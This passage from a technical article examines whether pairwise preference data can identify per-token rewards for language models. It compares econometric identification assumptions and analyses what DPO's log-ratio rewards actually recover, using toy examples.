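The calculation works only if y₁ and y₂ have different returns, since otherwise judges would split evenly between them whatever λ was. It also relies heavily on the nested logit's structure. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study a more flexible model, the correlated probit, in which the random terms are normal and can have any correlations. They prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations fit the same pairwise probabilities. Three responses give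 three such probabilities, but the probit has four unknowns even after fixing the level and the scale. The nested logit in the example has only three unknowns: the two differences in returns and λ.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that asking people for the best of three responses identifies the correlations. The example shows why a three-way choice carries extra information. When judges see all three responses at once, 78% choose y₁, 10.6% choose y₂ and 11.3% choose y₃. The weakest response, y₃, now narrowly beats y₂, because most people who like the opening that y₁ and y₂ share choose y₁. A writer who follows the nested recursive logit would produce the responses in the same proportions. The writer's output therefore doesn't match judges' pairwise verdicts, although it did in the plain model without discounting.

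Three-way choices still depend only on each response's total return, so they can show how the random terms are related but not how the reward is distributed within a response.

### What a plain Bradley-Terry fit gets wrong

If comparisons of responses with a long shared opening are less noisy, a reward model that doesn't account for this will exaggerate the differences between those responses. The error affects even the reward gap between two last tokens, which comparisons would otherwise identify. In the example, if y₁ and y₂ differ only in their last token, the true gap is 1, but the plain model estimates it as 2.

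The error also spreads to comparisons between nests. The table shows the scores that a plain Bradley-Terry model assigns given unlimited verdicts, divided equally among the listed pairs, with y₃'s score set to 0.

| Pairs in the data | Score of y₁ | Score of y₂ | Score of y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁–y₃ and y₂–y₃ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| y₁–y₂ and y₂–y₃ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| y₁–y₂ and y₁–y₃ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 2.46 | 0.80 | 0 |

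Only the first dataset, which has no comparison within the nest, gives the true returns. The third makes y₂ and y₃ look equally good. The model can even get the order wrong. If y₃ had a true return of 0.5 instead of 0, the same two comparisons would place it above y₂, whose true return is 1.

*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) proves that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores can depend on which responses the developer samples. Sampling several continuations of the same opening can therefore change the scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding copies of existing responses should leave the learned reward unchanged, and also considers near-copies. A plain Bradley-Terry fit can fail this requirement when near-copies add more low-noise pairs to the data.

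When λ is known, the developer only has to divide the score difference by λ for pairs within the nest before computing the loss. A full token tree needs a scale for every prefix at which two responses diverge, and the log odds are the difference in returns divided by that scale. Setting the scales with a rule based on the length of the shared prefix would reduce the number of unknowns, but a wrong rule would distort the returns in a new way.

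A shared opening may lower the noise or raise it. An annotator who dislikes formal greetings will mark down both responses that contain one, so that source of disagreement disappears from the comparison. The remaining difference may also be easier to spot. But an annotator reading two 400-token answers that differ in one figure may miss the difference and guess, which would bring the log odds closer to zero.

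A direct test would use sets of three responses, two of which continue the same opening, and ask annotators to compare each pair. In the plain model, the log odds of y₁ over y₂ plus those of y₂ over y₃ equal the log odds of y₁ over y₃. With the returns above and λ = 0.5, the sum exceeds the log odds of y₁ over y₃ by 1, and about 100 verdicts per pair would be enough to put this gap two standard errors from zero. If λ were 0.9, the gap would be only 0.11, and reaching two standard errors would take about 6,500 verdicts per pair.

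Even a clear gap would not establish its cause. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that correlation between routes that share roads differs from correlation between one traveller's repeated trips, and that a flexible model can predict well without separating the two. The same problem arises with annotators, since someone who always favours formal prose will favour it in many pairs, whether or not the responses share an opening. To separate that taste from the effect of a shared opening, a study would need several verdicts from each annotator and a record of who gave them.

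## Assumptions that make per-token rewards identifiable

Changing the noise model still leaves one free number at each unfinished prefix. To remove it, an analyst needs an assumption about the rewards or another kind of data. One more independent equation for each unfinished prefix gives every token a definite reward. These are the true rewards only if the equations are true, which is often hard to believe for text. The discount factor below is 1 unless stated otherwise. An analyst who did not know the discount factor would also need exclusion restrictions.

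### An anchor action

Econometricians most often use an anchor action. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* states the assumption, each state s has a known action a_s with

r(s, a_s) = 0,

and the anchor may differ from state to state.

The natural anchor for text is the token that ends the response, because it is available after every prefix and nothing follows it. Suppose a writer of the toy language can now stop at any point, so the empty response, "a" and "b" are also possible responses. Suppose also that the reward for stopping is always 0. Potential shaping would change the reward for stopping at s from 0 to −Φ(s), since a finished response has a potential of zero. Because the reward for stopping must stay at 0, Φ(s) must be zero at every unfinished prefix.

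Comparisons then identify the rewards one token at a time. Let R(s) be the total reward for the tokens in prefix s. A response that stops at s has a return of R(s), and one that adds the token v before stopping has a return of R(s) + r(s, v). The log odds that judges prefer the longer response are therefore r(s, v). In the toy language, judges prefer "ba" to "b" 88% of the time, so the reward for adding "a" after "b" is 2. They prefer "a" to the empty response 73% of the time, so the reward for starting with "a" is 1. Judges need not compare the two responses directly, because comparing each with the same third response gives the same difference in return.

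A writer's choices lead to the same answer. Stopping has a long-run value of 0, so the logit formula gives V(s) = −log π(end | s), and the reward is

r(s, v) = log π(v | s) + log π(end | sv) − log π(end | s).

With the toy rewards, the writer opens with *a* 44% of the time, opens with *b* 51% and stops immediately 5.4%. After *a*, the writer stops a third of the time. The reward for opening with *a* is therefore log(0.44 × 0.333 / 0.054), which is 1 apart from rounding.

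Any language model supplies these probabilities, so the calculation is easy to run on real text. But it relies on the probability of stopping in the middle of a sentence, which is tiny and hard to estimate. If a model estimates one in a billion and the correct figure is one in ten million, the estimated reward is off by 4.6 units. Other anchors are worse. With a comma, for example, V(s) would depend on the probability of a comma after s, then of a second comma, and so on up to the length limit.

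A more basic problem is that readers mind when a response breaks off. Let e(s) be the true reward for stopping at s. An analyst who sets it to zero will estimate

r(s, v) + e(sv) − e(s),

which is the true reward plus a shaping term with e as its potential. Take the response "The total is 42", with four tokens, of which only the last has any value, a reward of 2. Suppose that stopping in mid-sentence costs 3 and that stopping before the first word or after the last costs nothing. The estimated rewards are −3 for "The", 0 for "total", 0 for "is" and 5 for "42". The first word takes the blame for opening a sentence and the last gets credit for closing it. These estimates fit every comparison perfectly, including comparisons of the cut responses.

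The assumption is easier to defend at the end of a sentence. If we apply it only there, we can identify the total reward of each complete sentence but not how that total is divided among its words. Even the end of a sentence can be a bad place to stop if the next sentence would have given the answer.

Econometricians differ on how much an anchor assumes. The lecture note calls it a normalization and not a restriction, and Kang and colleagues point out that the analyst can choose the anchor and its reward arbitrarily without changing the optimal policy. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the model fits all the choices. Abbring and Daljord explain why these views are compatible. Choice data cannot refute a reference utility of zero, but the assumption can still affect predictions about new circumstances. An analyst can therefore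 use any anchor to reproduce the writer's behaviour, but needs one with the correct reward to recover the reward for "42".

Some settings do have a believable anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments and choose at each episode whether to continue or leave. Lee and colleagues treat leaving as final and set its reward to zero, which lets them separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of later ones. They use the chapter text to describe the state. When they evaluate pricing policies, they find that making weaker episodes free keeps people reading and can raise later purchases.

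Readers in the fiction study choose to leave, and what they do instead probably depends little on the chapter they just finished, though a cliffhanger might bother them. An annotator who reads a truncated answer hasn't chosen to stop. The anchor in the fiction study also identifies only the value of an episode, not the values of the words in it.

### A known average reward

An anchor fixes the reward of one action. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that fixing an average is enough. Let ν be a known policy and g a known function of the state, and assume that in every state

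Σₐ ν(a | s)·r(s, a) = g(s).

If ν always picks the same action in a given state, this is an anchor. If ν gives all actions equal probability and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero.

On a token tree with g equal to zero, the solution is a familiar quantity. Let W(s) be the expected return from s onward when ν chooses the remaining tokens. With W as the potential, shaping turns each reward into

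r(s, v) + W(sv) − W(s),

which is the advantage of v under ν. Advantages average to zero under their own policy, so this reward satisfies the assumption. Working back from the finished responses shows that no other potential does. Van der Laan and colleagues' general formula has the same form when g is zero: an action's long-run value under ν, minus the average of that value over ν.

| Prefix | Next token | True reward | Zero average under a fair coin | Zero average under a writer who picks a 90% of the time |
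|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt) | a | 1 | 0 | −0.08 |
| (prompt) | b | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| a | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | a | 2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| b | b | 0 | −1 | −1.80 |

All three sets of rewards give the same comparisons. The normalized columns contain only advantages, which comparisons of whole responses already determine. These advantages equal the true rewards only if the true rewards average to zero after every prefix, which means that no prefix offers better next tokens, on average, than any other.

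Text often violates this assumption. Suppose a competent model has written out the working of a calculation and gives the correct result next with 99% probability. If the average reward at that point is zero, the correct result must have a reward close to zero, even though it is what the reader asked for, and a wrong result gets a large negative reward. These rewards are a poor measure of what readers value, though they may be a sensible way to assign blame. DPO has its own normalization, which involves the reference model.

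The function g need not be zero. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest estimating it from auxiliary data on the observed rewards of actions drawn from ν. For text, annotators would have to rate sampled next tokens after each prefix. Only the average for each prefix matters, so errors in individual ratings could cancel, but annotators would still have to rate each token without regard to what follows.

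### Features that recur across prefixes

No prefix occurs twice on a token tree, but similar things happen at many prefixes. An analyst can exploit this by assuming that a token's reward depends on a short list of features, such as whether it completes a correct figure or begins an apology:

r(s, v) = θ₁·φ₁(s, v) + … + θ_d·φ_d(s, v).

The analyst knows the features φ and wants the weights θ. Let F(y) be the list of feature totals over a response y. The return is then θ·F(y), and the log odds that judges prefer y₁ to y₂ are

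θ·(F(y₁) − F(y₂)).

Each compared pair gives one linear equation in θ. If we write the differences F(y₁) − F(y₂) as the rows of a matrix, the comparisons determine θ if and only if the matrix has rank d, meaning that d of its rows are linearly independent. Pairs from different prompts can go into the same matrix because the weights θ are the same for every prompt.

The rank condition also means that no shaping potential can change the reward while keeping it in this form. Such a change would have to alter the weights by some δ for which δ·F(y) is the same for every response to a prompt, and when the rank is d, the only such δ is zero.

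Suppose the features are the number of correct figures and the number of hedges such as "perhaps". The first response has one figure and no hedges, the second has one figure and two hedges, and the third has neither. Judges prefer the first to the third 73% of the time, so a figure is worth 1. They split evenly between the second and the third, so two hedges cancel one figure and each hedge is worth −0.5. The feature differences in these two comparisons are (1, 0) and (1, 2), which have rank 2.

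Now suppose the features are the number of reasoning steps and the number of tokens, in a dataset where every step takes exactly 20 tokens. The differences are (1, 20), (2, 40) and so on, which have rank 1. If each extra step raises the log odds by 1, the reward may be 1 per step and 0 per token, 0 per step and 0.05 per token, or 3 per step and -0.1 per token. We therefore cannot tell from the verdicts whether judges like reasoning or long answers. Adding pairs in which the same number of steps takes different numbers of tokens would solve this.

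A small amount of variation is not enough in practice. If one comparison adds a step of 19 tokens and another adds a step of 21, the rank is 2. But with 1,000 verdicts on each pair, the standard error on the reward for a step is about 1.0 when adding the step raises the log odds by 1 in both comparisons. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) likewise note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the stability of their identification results depends on how well conditioned the equations are.

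Cao and colleagues also show that whether choices identify a reward can depend on whether states recur. They consider a reward that doesn't change over time, a fixed number of steps and a known final reward. If the starting state can never recur, adding the same amount to the reward for every action there changes no choice, so choices don't identify the reward even up to one overall constant. If states recur, and different plans visit them in sufficiently varied proportions, choices identify the reward up to that constant.

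In their example, A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. For paths of seven states that start at A, the numbers of visits to A, B and C can be (3, 2, 2), (3, 3, 1) or (4, 3, 0). These counts are linearly independent, so if rewards depended only on the state and a judge gave each path a total score, the scores of three paths with different counts would determine all three rewards. Comparisons between paths would leave an additive constant unknown, because adding 1 to every reward raises every path's total by 7.

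Learning from trajectory-level feedback follows the same algebra. A learner that receives one score per trajectory can regress the scores on the feature totals, which determines the weights if the totals have full rank. Rawat and Rust cite a 2004 result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that a learner can imitate an expert without identifying the weights, by matching the expert's expected feature totals. Many different weights may explain the same behaviour.

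In text, it is hard to find features whose value does not depend on context. For example, a correct figure is useful the first time it appears but redundant the third time, and the word "not" can make a sentence true or false. An analyst can add features for such cases, but each one requires more variation in the data. If every token after every prefix has its own feature, there are as many weights as rewards, so the rank condition fails and the potentials are again unidentified.

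A neural network that scores each token and sums the scores lies between these extremes. Similar prefixes share parameters, so training can produce definite scores. The way the network generalizes then replaces the features in determining those scores, so two architectures that fit the verdicts equally well may divide the credit among tokens differently.

### The same reward in two environments

Another approach leaves the rewards unrestricted and uses the choices of a second agent. Cao and colleagues consider two agents who have the same reward but face different transition probabilities or have different known discount factors. Each agent's choices determine the reward up to shaping. The shaping terms depend on the transitions and the discount factor, so they differ between the agents, and the true reward must be consistent with both agents' choices.

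Ambiguity remains if some potentials Φ and Ψ satisfy

γ₁·E₁[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = γ₂·E₂[Ψ(s′)] − Ψ(s)

for every state and action, where the subscripts refer to the two environments. If this happens only when at least one of the potentials is constant, Cao and colleagues call the pair value-distinguishing, and they prove that the two sets of choices then identify the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping: any non-trivial solution yields a second reward that fits all the observations. With S states and K actions there are KS equations in 2S unknowns, so environments that differ enough will usually meet the condition.

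The toy language shows how a second environment helps. Suppose an editor swaps the first token, a for b or b for a, before the writer continues. Without the editor, the log odds of opening with a are 1 + (0.69 − 2.13) = −0.43. With the editor, choosing a leads to the prefix with the higher continuation value, so the log odds are 1 + (2.13 − 0.69) = 2.43. Averaging the two log odds cancels the continuation values and leaves 1, the true gap between the opening rewards.

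*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposed observing behaviour in several environments. It shows that a learner who can choose any environment needs only on the order of log(d/ε) of them to identify a reward on d states to within ε. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the theory to any number of experts and to rewards built from features. It suggests that a single expert who adapts to a changing environment could also supply the data, for example with simulated robots that differ in friction or mass.

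Appending tokens offers no such variation, because token v after prefix s always produces sv, whoever the writer is. Two language models with different policies still change the prefix in the same way when they append the same token. Banning some tokens doesn't help either, because shaping still leaves choices unchanged on the pruned tree.

The swapping editor avoids this only by assuming, oddly, that the writer still earns 1 for typing an "a" that no reader will see. If the reward depends on the text that remains on the page, the swap just relabels the keys. A language model that uses tools is a more promising case, because the same search query can return different results from two search engines. This variation could help identify rewards for issuing queries, but it would not separate the rewards of ordinary words.

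Observing two writers who share the same rewards but have different, known per-token discount factors would identify somewhat more. In the toy language, the log odds of opening with a are −0.43 for a writer with a gamma of 1 and 0.28 for one with a gamma of 0.5. The gap between the opening rewards can be calculated from these two values. Having both writers reduces the free numbers from three to two, or from seven to four with three-token responses. But it is unclear where an analyst would find two such writers.

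### Rewards that depend only on the state

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning derives a reward from a classifier's score. Rawat and Rust describe how Fu and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2018, tried to separate the reward from the rest of that score. They write the score as

g(s) + gamma·h(s′) − h(s),

where g estimates the reward and h is a potential. They prove that if transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, ideal training recovers the reward and the soft value, each up to a constant. If the reward also depends on the action, g needs the action as an input, and changes in h can then offset changes in g.

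This separation helped when Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant robot. A policy trained by an imitation method that does not separate out the reward failed completely, while an agent retrained with the recovered reward learned to crawl.

Cao and colleagues find that the theorem needs a more precise condition on the transitions. They call two states linked if a single earlier state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. In a discounted problem with no last step and deterministic transitions, choices identify a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

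The state-only assumption doesn't exclude any rewards on a token tree. Transitions are deterministic and the prefix sv contains the token v, so we can rewrite any reward for choosing v after s as a reward for reaching sv. Linking also fails, because each prefix has only one predecessor and only siblings are linked. In the toy language, we can raise the reward for reaching b by 1 and lower the rewards for reaching ba and bb by 1 without changing any choice or comparison.

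If a writer can stop anywhere and the analyst treats all finished responses as a single state, every prefix can lead either to that state or to a longer prefix. The finished state therefore links all the longer prefixes. But treating finished responses as one state gives stopping the same value everywhere, which is the doubtful anchor assumption again.

State-only rewards are more useful when different texts lead to the same situation. In a written record of a chess game, for example, several move orders can produce the same position. If an analyst assumes that only the position matters and treats it as the state, the states no longer form a tree. Most prose has no comparable summary of everything that matters about the text so far.

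### Labels on unfinished responses

Annotators could also judge partial responses. If they judged only the text written so far, comparing a prefix with the same prefix plus one token would reveal that token's reward, as with the stopping anchor. If they imagined how the text would continue, their judgments would instead reflect how they expected it to turn out. Rashid and colleagues note that people find incomplete sequences hard to compare and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons.

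They create the missing labels by inheritance. If annotators preferred response y₁ to y₂, the training procedure counts the first i tokens of y₁ as preferred to the first i tokens of y₂, for every length i. A Bradley-Terry model then learns a score for each prefix. Rashid and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive model, the scores satisfy

σ(score(p₁) − score(p₂)) = P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | y₁ begins with p₁, y₂ begins with p₂),

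where σ turns log odds into a probability. The probability on the right covers both the judges' verdicts and the continuations in the dataset.

These scores are no longer arbitrary, but they measure how well a prefix is likely to turn out when continued by whoever wrote the data. In the toy language, the second token affects the return only after b. The table shows how the inherited labels change with what the writer tends to write after b, with the rewards and judges held fixed.

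| Chance that the writer picks a after b | Share of pairs in which the response starting with a wins | Score of a minus score of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 88% | 32% | −0.74 |
| 100% | 27% | −1.00 |

The true reward for opening with a is always 1 higher than for opening with b, but the score gap equals 1 only in the first row, where the writer's later tokens all have zero reward. If a developer gathered new responses from a better writer, the scores of the same prefixes would therefore change even though the judges' tastes had not.

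A Bradley-Terry model also cannot always fit the inherited labels exactly, however large the network. Suppose a third opening, c, always leads to a return of 2, and the writer tosses a fair coin after b. Responses that start with c beat those that start with a 73% of the time, and a and b split evenly. A Bradley-Terry model would then predict that c beats b 73% of the time as well, but the actual figure is 69%. Averaging over continuations does not preserve the Bradley-Terry form, so in such cases no set of scores satisfies the equation for every pair.

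Prospects may be more useful than rewards for guiding a decoder, because the decoder has to choose tokens based on where they are likely to lead. The increase in score when a token is added resembles an advantage under the policy of the people who wrote the data, so it should not be read as that token's own contribution.

| Assumption | Data needed | Quantity recovered | Main weakness for text |
|---|---|---|---|
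| Stopping earns zero after every prefix | Comparisons of responses cut at different points, or a writer's stopping probabilities | Every per-token reward | Readers dislike unfinished sentences |
| Rewards average to zero under a known policy | Comparisons of whole responses, or choices | Advantages under that policy | Some prefixes offer better next tokens than others |
| Rewards are weighted sums of known features | Comparisons whose feature differences have full rank | The weights, and so every per-token reward | A feature's value often depends on context |
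| Two environments share one reward | Choices in both environments | Rewards up to a constant | Appending a token has the same effect everywhere |
| Rewards depend only on the state | Choices in a problem where all states are linked | Rewards up to a constant | Only sibling prefixes are linked |
| Prefixes inherit the labels of finished responses | Comparisons of whole responses | A prefix's prospects under the data's writers | Scores change when the writers change |

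## What token-level preference optimization recovers

A model trained with DPO gives a definite score to every token, even though comparisons of whole responses leave one number undetermined at each unfinished prefix. The score is the log-ratio reward, which is beta times the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, usually the model before preference training. The derivation of DPO shows what determines the numbers that the annotators' comparisons leave open.

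### DPO for whole responses

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that a model produces the response y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, and G(y) the return. In their 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from preferences, which is to maximize the average, over the model's own responses, of

G(y) − beta·log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

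The average of the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference. A larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference.

To find the best model, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(G(y)/beta) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(G(y)/beta) over all responses. Taking logs and rearranging gives

G(y) = beta·log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + beta·log Z.

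Substituting this for G(y) turns the objective into beta·log Z minus beta times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on the model π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so the best model is π*.

Nobody can compute Z for real text, because the sum runs over every possible response. But Z is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry log odds:

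G(y₁) − G(y₂) = beta·log(π*(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)) − beta·log(π*(y₂) / π_ref(y₂)).

DPO puts the model in training in place of π* and adjusts it to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible.

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, in proportion to the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong verdict. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the update gives every token in the preferred response the same weight. If the two responses share an opening, the increase and decrease cancel for those tokens. A single verdict therefore does not distinguish the tokens that made the response preferred from the others after the shared opening.

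### The derivation token by token

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat the argument for a model that chooses one token at a time. The return is now the sum of the per-token rewards r(s, v), and the best model looks ahead from each prefix:

Q(s, v) = r(s, v) + beta·log π_ref(v | s) + V(sv)

V(s) = beta·log Σ_v exp(Q(s, v)/beta)

π*(v | s) = exp((Q(s, v) − V(s))/beta).

These are the equations of dynamic discrete choice without discounting. The noise has scale beta, and the reward includes an extra term that favours tokens the reference model is likely to produce. A finished response has a value of zero.

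The log-ratio reward follows in two steps. Taking logs of the last equation gives beta·log π*(v | s) = Q(s, v) − V(s). Replacing Q(s, v) with the first equation and moving the reference term to the left gives

beta·log(π*(v | s) / π_ref(v | s)) = r(s, v) + V(sv) − V(s).

The log-ratio reward is therefore the true reward plus a shaping term, with the soft value as the potential. When the log-ratio rewards are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the return minus the prompt's value, G(y) − V(prompt). Two responses to the same prompt share V(prompt), so the difference between their sums equals the difference between their returns.

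This leads to the same loss as the whole-response derivation, and V(prompt) equals beta·log Z. The two derivations agree because any distribution over responses is a product of next-token probabilities. The token-level derivation gives a new interpretation of the trained model, but it uses no new data and puts no new constraint on the rewards.

The cancellation requires the current prefix and token to determine the next prefix. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) gives the general case, where the sum also includes, for each step, the expected value of the next state minus its actual value. This difference is zero for ordinary text. But suppose a model sends a query to a search engine and is equally likely to land in a state worth 2 or a state worth 0. The log-ratio for the query reflects the expected value of 1 in both cases. The log-ratios therefore understate the return by 1 when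 the model reaches the better state and overstate it by 1 when it reaches the worse one, so the difference between the two responses' log-ratios doesn't match the difference in their returns.

### One restriction at every prefix

In the toy language, let beta be 1 and let the reference model choose each token by a fair coin toss. Working back from the end gives V(a) = 0, V(b) = log((e² + 1)/2) = 1.43 and V(prompt) = log((e¹ + e^1.43)/2) = 1.24.

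| Prefix | Next token | True reward | Value of next prefix | Value of current prefix | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt) | a | 1 | 0 | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| (prompt) | b | 0 | 1.43 | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| a | a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | a | 2 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| b | b | 0 | 0 | 1.43 | −1.43 |

The trained model's probabilities give the same figures. The model opens with *a* 39.3% of the time, and log(0.393/0.5) is −0.24. It opens with *b* 60.7% of the time, and log(0.607/0.5) is 0.19.

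The log-ratio rewards add up to −0.24 for aa and ab, 0.76 for ba and −1.24 for bb. Adding 1.24 to each total gives the true returns of 1, 1, 2 and 0, so the differences between whole responses are correct. The differences between single tokens are not, since the true reward for opening with a is 1 higher than for opening with b, but the log-ratio reward is 0.43 lower.

With a uniform reference, each log-ratio is the token's log-probability plus a constant, here 0.69. It is thus the same pseudo-reward that fits any record of choices in dynamic discrete choice. Van der Laan and colleagues add a normalization to obtain a unique reward, whereas DPO has one built in. Write ρ(s, v) for the log-ratio reward. After every prefix,

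Σ_v π_ref(v | s)·exp(ρ(s, v)/beta) = Σ_v π(v | s) = 1,

because next-token probabilities sum to one. At the last token, this equation means that the prefix has a soft value of zero under ρ. The token before it then has no future value to add, so its prefix has a soft value of zero too, and so on back to the prompt.

This supplies one equation for each unfinished prefix, which is the number missing. Shaping lowers the soft value of each prefix by the potential at that prefix, so only one potential function can make every soft value zero. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues prove for whole responses that, among rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt, exactly one has the log-ratio form. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also describes DPO as selecting one reward from this class through the normalizer Z.

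In econometric terms, this is a normalization that serves the same purpose as an anchor action. The log-ratios satisfy the equation whatever people prefer, because probabilities sum to 1. For the annotators' own rewards to satisfy it, exp(reward/beta) would have to average 1 over the reference model's choices after every prefix. In the toy language, the average at the prompt is (e + 1)/2, or about 1.86, so the annotators' rewards don't satisfy it, but comparisons of whole responses can't reveal this.

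The normalization also makes the scores depend on the reference model. In the table, the true rewards, the judges and beta stay fixed, and only how often the reference model picks a after b changes.

| Prefix | Next token | True reward | Reference picks a after b 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt) | a | 1 | 0.22 | −0.24 | −0.55 |
| (prompt) | b | 0 | −0.28 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
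| b | a | 2 | 1.51 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| b | b | 0 | −0.49 | −1.43 | −1.91 |

All three columns imply the same preferences, apart from rounding. The valued token scores 0.09 when the reference model tends to write it, and the opening b receives most of the credit. If the reference model rarely writes it, the token scores 1.51 and a becomes the better opening.

Beta also changes how credit is divided among tokens. With the fair-coin reference and a beta of 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, the token a scores −0.86 as an opening and 0.07 after b. As beta grows, the scores approach ordinary advantages under the reference model, which are zero for both openings. As beta shrinks towards zero, they approach advantages under the best continuation, which are −1 for opening with a and 0 for opening with b.

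The log-ratio measures the advantage of a token for a writer who weighs the return against a penalty for departing from the reference model. Unlimited verdicts identify this advantage if the reference model and beta are known, just as they identify the advantage under any other specified policy. But no annotator was that writer, and the advantage changes when the developer picks a different reference model or beta.

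*From r to Q* also uses the normalization to explain why the scores of preferred responses often fall during DPO when developers have first fine-tuned the reference model on those responses. Averaged over the reference model's choices, the log-ratio reward after a prefix is minus beta times a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the trained model differs from the reference model. A shift common to all responses to a prompt does not affect preferences, so the fall does not mean that the model now rates the preferred responses as worse.

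### Q-functions and dense rewards

Two claims in *From r to Q* seem to imply that preference optimization recovers more than an advantage. One is that rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one on a token tree. To prove it, suppose that two reward functions differ, and work back from the ends of the responses to the first place where they do. All later rewards agree, so the next prefix has the same value under both, and the Q-values must differ at that place. Conversely, any table of Q-values gives a reward, r(s, v) = Q(s, v) − beta·log π_ref(v | s) − V(sv). Earlier versions of this result needed a discount factor below 1, but it holds without one on a tree because no prefix recurs.

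The proof is sound, but it starts from a known Q-function, and next-token probabilities give only the differences between Q-values after the same prefix. A language model computes its probabilities from logits, one number per token, by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. *From r to Q* takes the logits as Q-values and concludes that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. But adding the same constant to all the logits after one prefix doesn't change the probabilities. In the toy language, suppose the logits are the Q-values of the true rewards, and add 5 to both logits after the prefix b. The probabilities stay the same, but the one-to-one map now returns −5 instead of 0 for opening with b, and 7 and 5 instead of 2 and 0 for the tokens after it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out this free constant and note that all the resulting rewards belong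 to one equivalence class.

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) extends the reading of logits as Q-values to models fine-tuned on example answers. Its theorem explicitly includes the constant as an unknown term that depends only on the prefix. It also suggests using the log-sum-exp of the logits as a value function. Comparing two prefixes by this value requires the unknown term to be the same for both, but the training loss depends only on probabilities, so it does not ensure this.

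A language model is the Q-function of some reward even if its training involved no human judgement. Evidence about what people value therefore has to come from the preference comparisons, not from this correspondence.

The other claim is that DPO can represent any dense reward (one spread over the tokens). The theorem proves that every class of rewards with the same Bradley-Terry preferences contains a member in log-ratio form. This follows from the shaping formula, provided that the reference model gives every token a nonzero probability. But not every individual reward has log-ratio form. Two sets of probabilities that each sum to 1 cannot have all their ratios above 1, so the log-ratio rewards for the tokens that can follow a prefix are never all positive. The toy language's true rewards don't have this form either, because log-ratios of 1 and 0 at the prompt, with a fair-coin reference,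 would require probabilities of 1.36 and 0.5.

Even the statement about classes assumes a model that can produce any next-token probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a real model's parameters can generate only a subset of the possible rewards. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and responses of three tokens, there are about 125 trillion independent differences between returns, far more than any model has parameters. If the true class lies outside that subset, DPO finds the subset's best fit to the pairs in its data, and a different selection of pairs can give a different fit.

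The mathematics proves that for any per-token reward, some set of next-token probabilities yields log-ratios with the same preferences, and that a known Q-function would determine the reward. It does not prove that the log-ratios equal the annotators' per-token rewards, and in the toy language they differ even in sign. *From r to Q* says that the training data determines how close the learned advantage comes to the true reward's advantage. That is right, because more comparisons can make the estimate of the advantage more precise, but they do not change the gap between the advantage and the reward.

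### How later methods justify their token scores

Comparisons determine only the total reward of a response, so methods that use scores for single tokens need an argument for how to divide that total. Selective preference optimization (SePO) trains a small model with DPO, scores tokens by that model's log-ratios, and then trains a larger model on only the highest-scoring tokens of preferred responses and the lowest-scoring tokens of rejected ones. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the reward of a response is the sum of its token rewards. Any total can be divided among the tokens, so this assumption is harmless, but it also gives no reason to prefer one division over another.

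Yang and colleagues start their proof from the formula r(s, v) = log-ratio + V(s) − V(sv) and sum it along a response, so that every value except the first cancels. They then conclude that DPO has fitted a token-level reward equal to the log-ratio, which they correctly call "another reward function" in the theorem. They also write that this reward marks the contribution of each token, but the values cancel only in the sum. For a single token, the missing terms, V(s) − V(sv), can be larger than the reward.

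Suppose judges prefer ba to aa. With the fair-coin reference, the rejected response has log-ratios of −0.24 and 0, so SePO would suppress its first a, the only token in the response with a positive true reward. This still makes sense as training, because opening with b leads to better responses, but it would be wrong to conclude that the judges disliked the a.

Yang and colleagues motivate their method with GPT-4 scores that put 80% of the reward in preferred responses on about 36% of the tokens. But how concentrated the reward is also depends on the convention for assigning it to tokens. A convention that puts all of the reward on the last token fits the same preferences.

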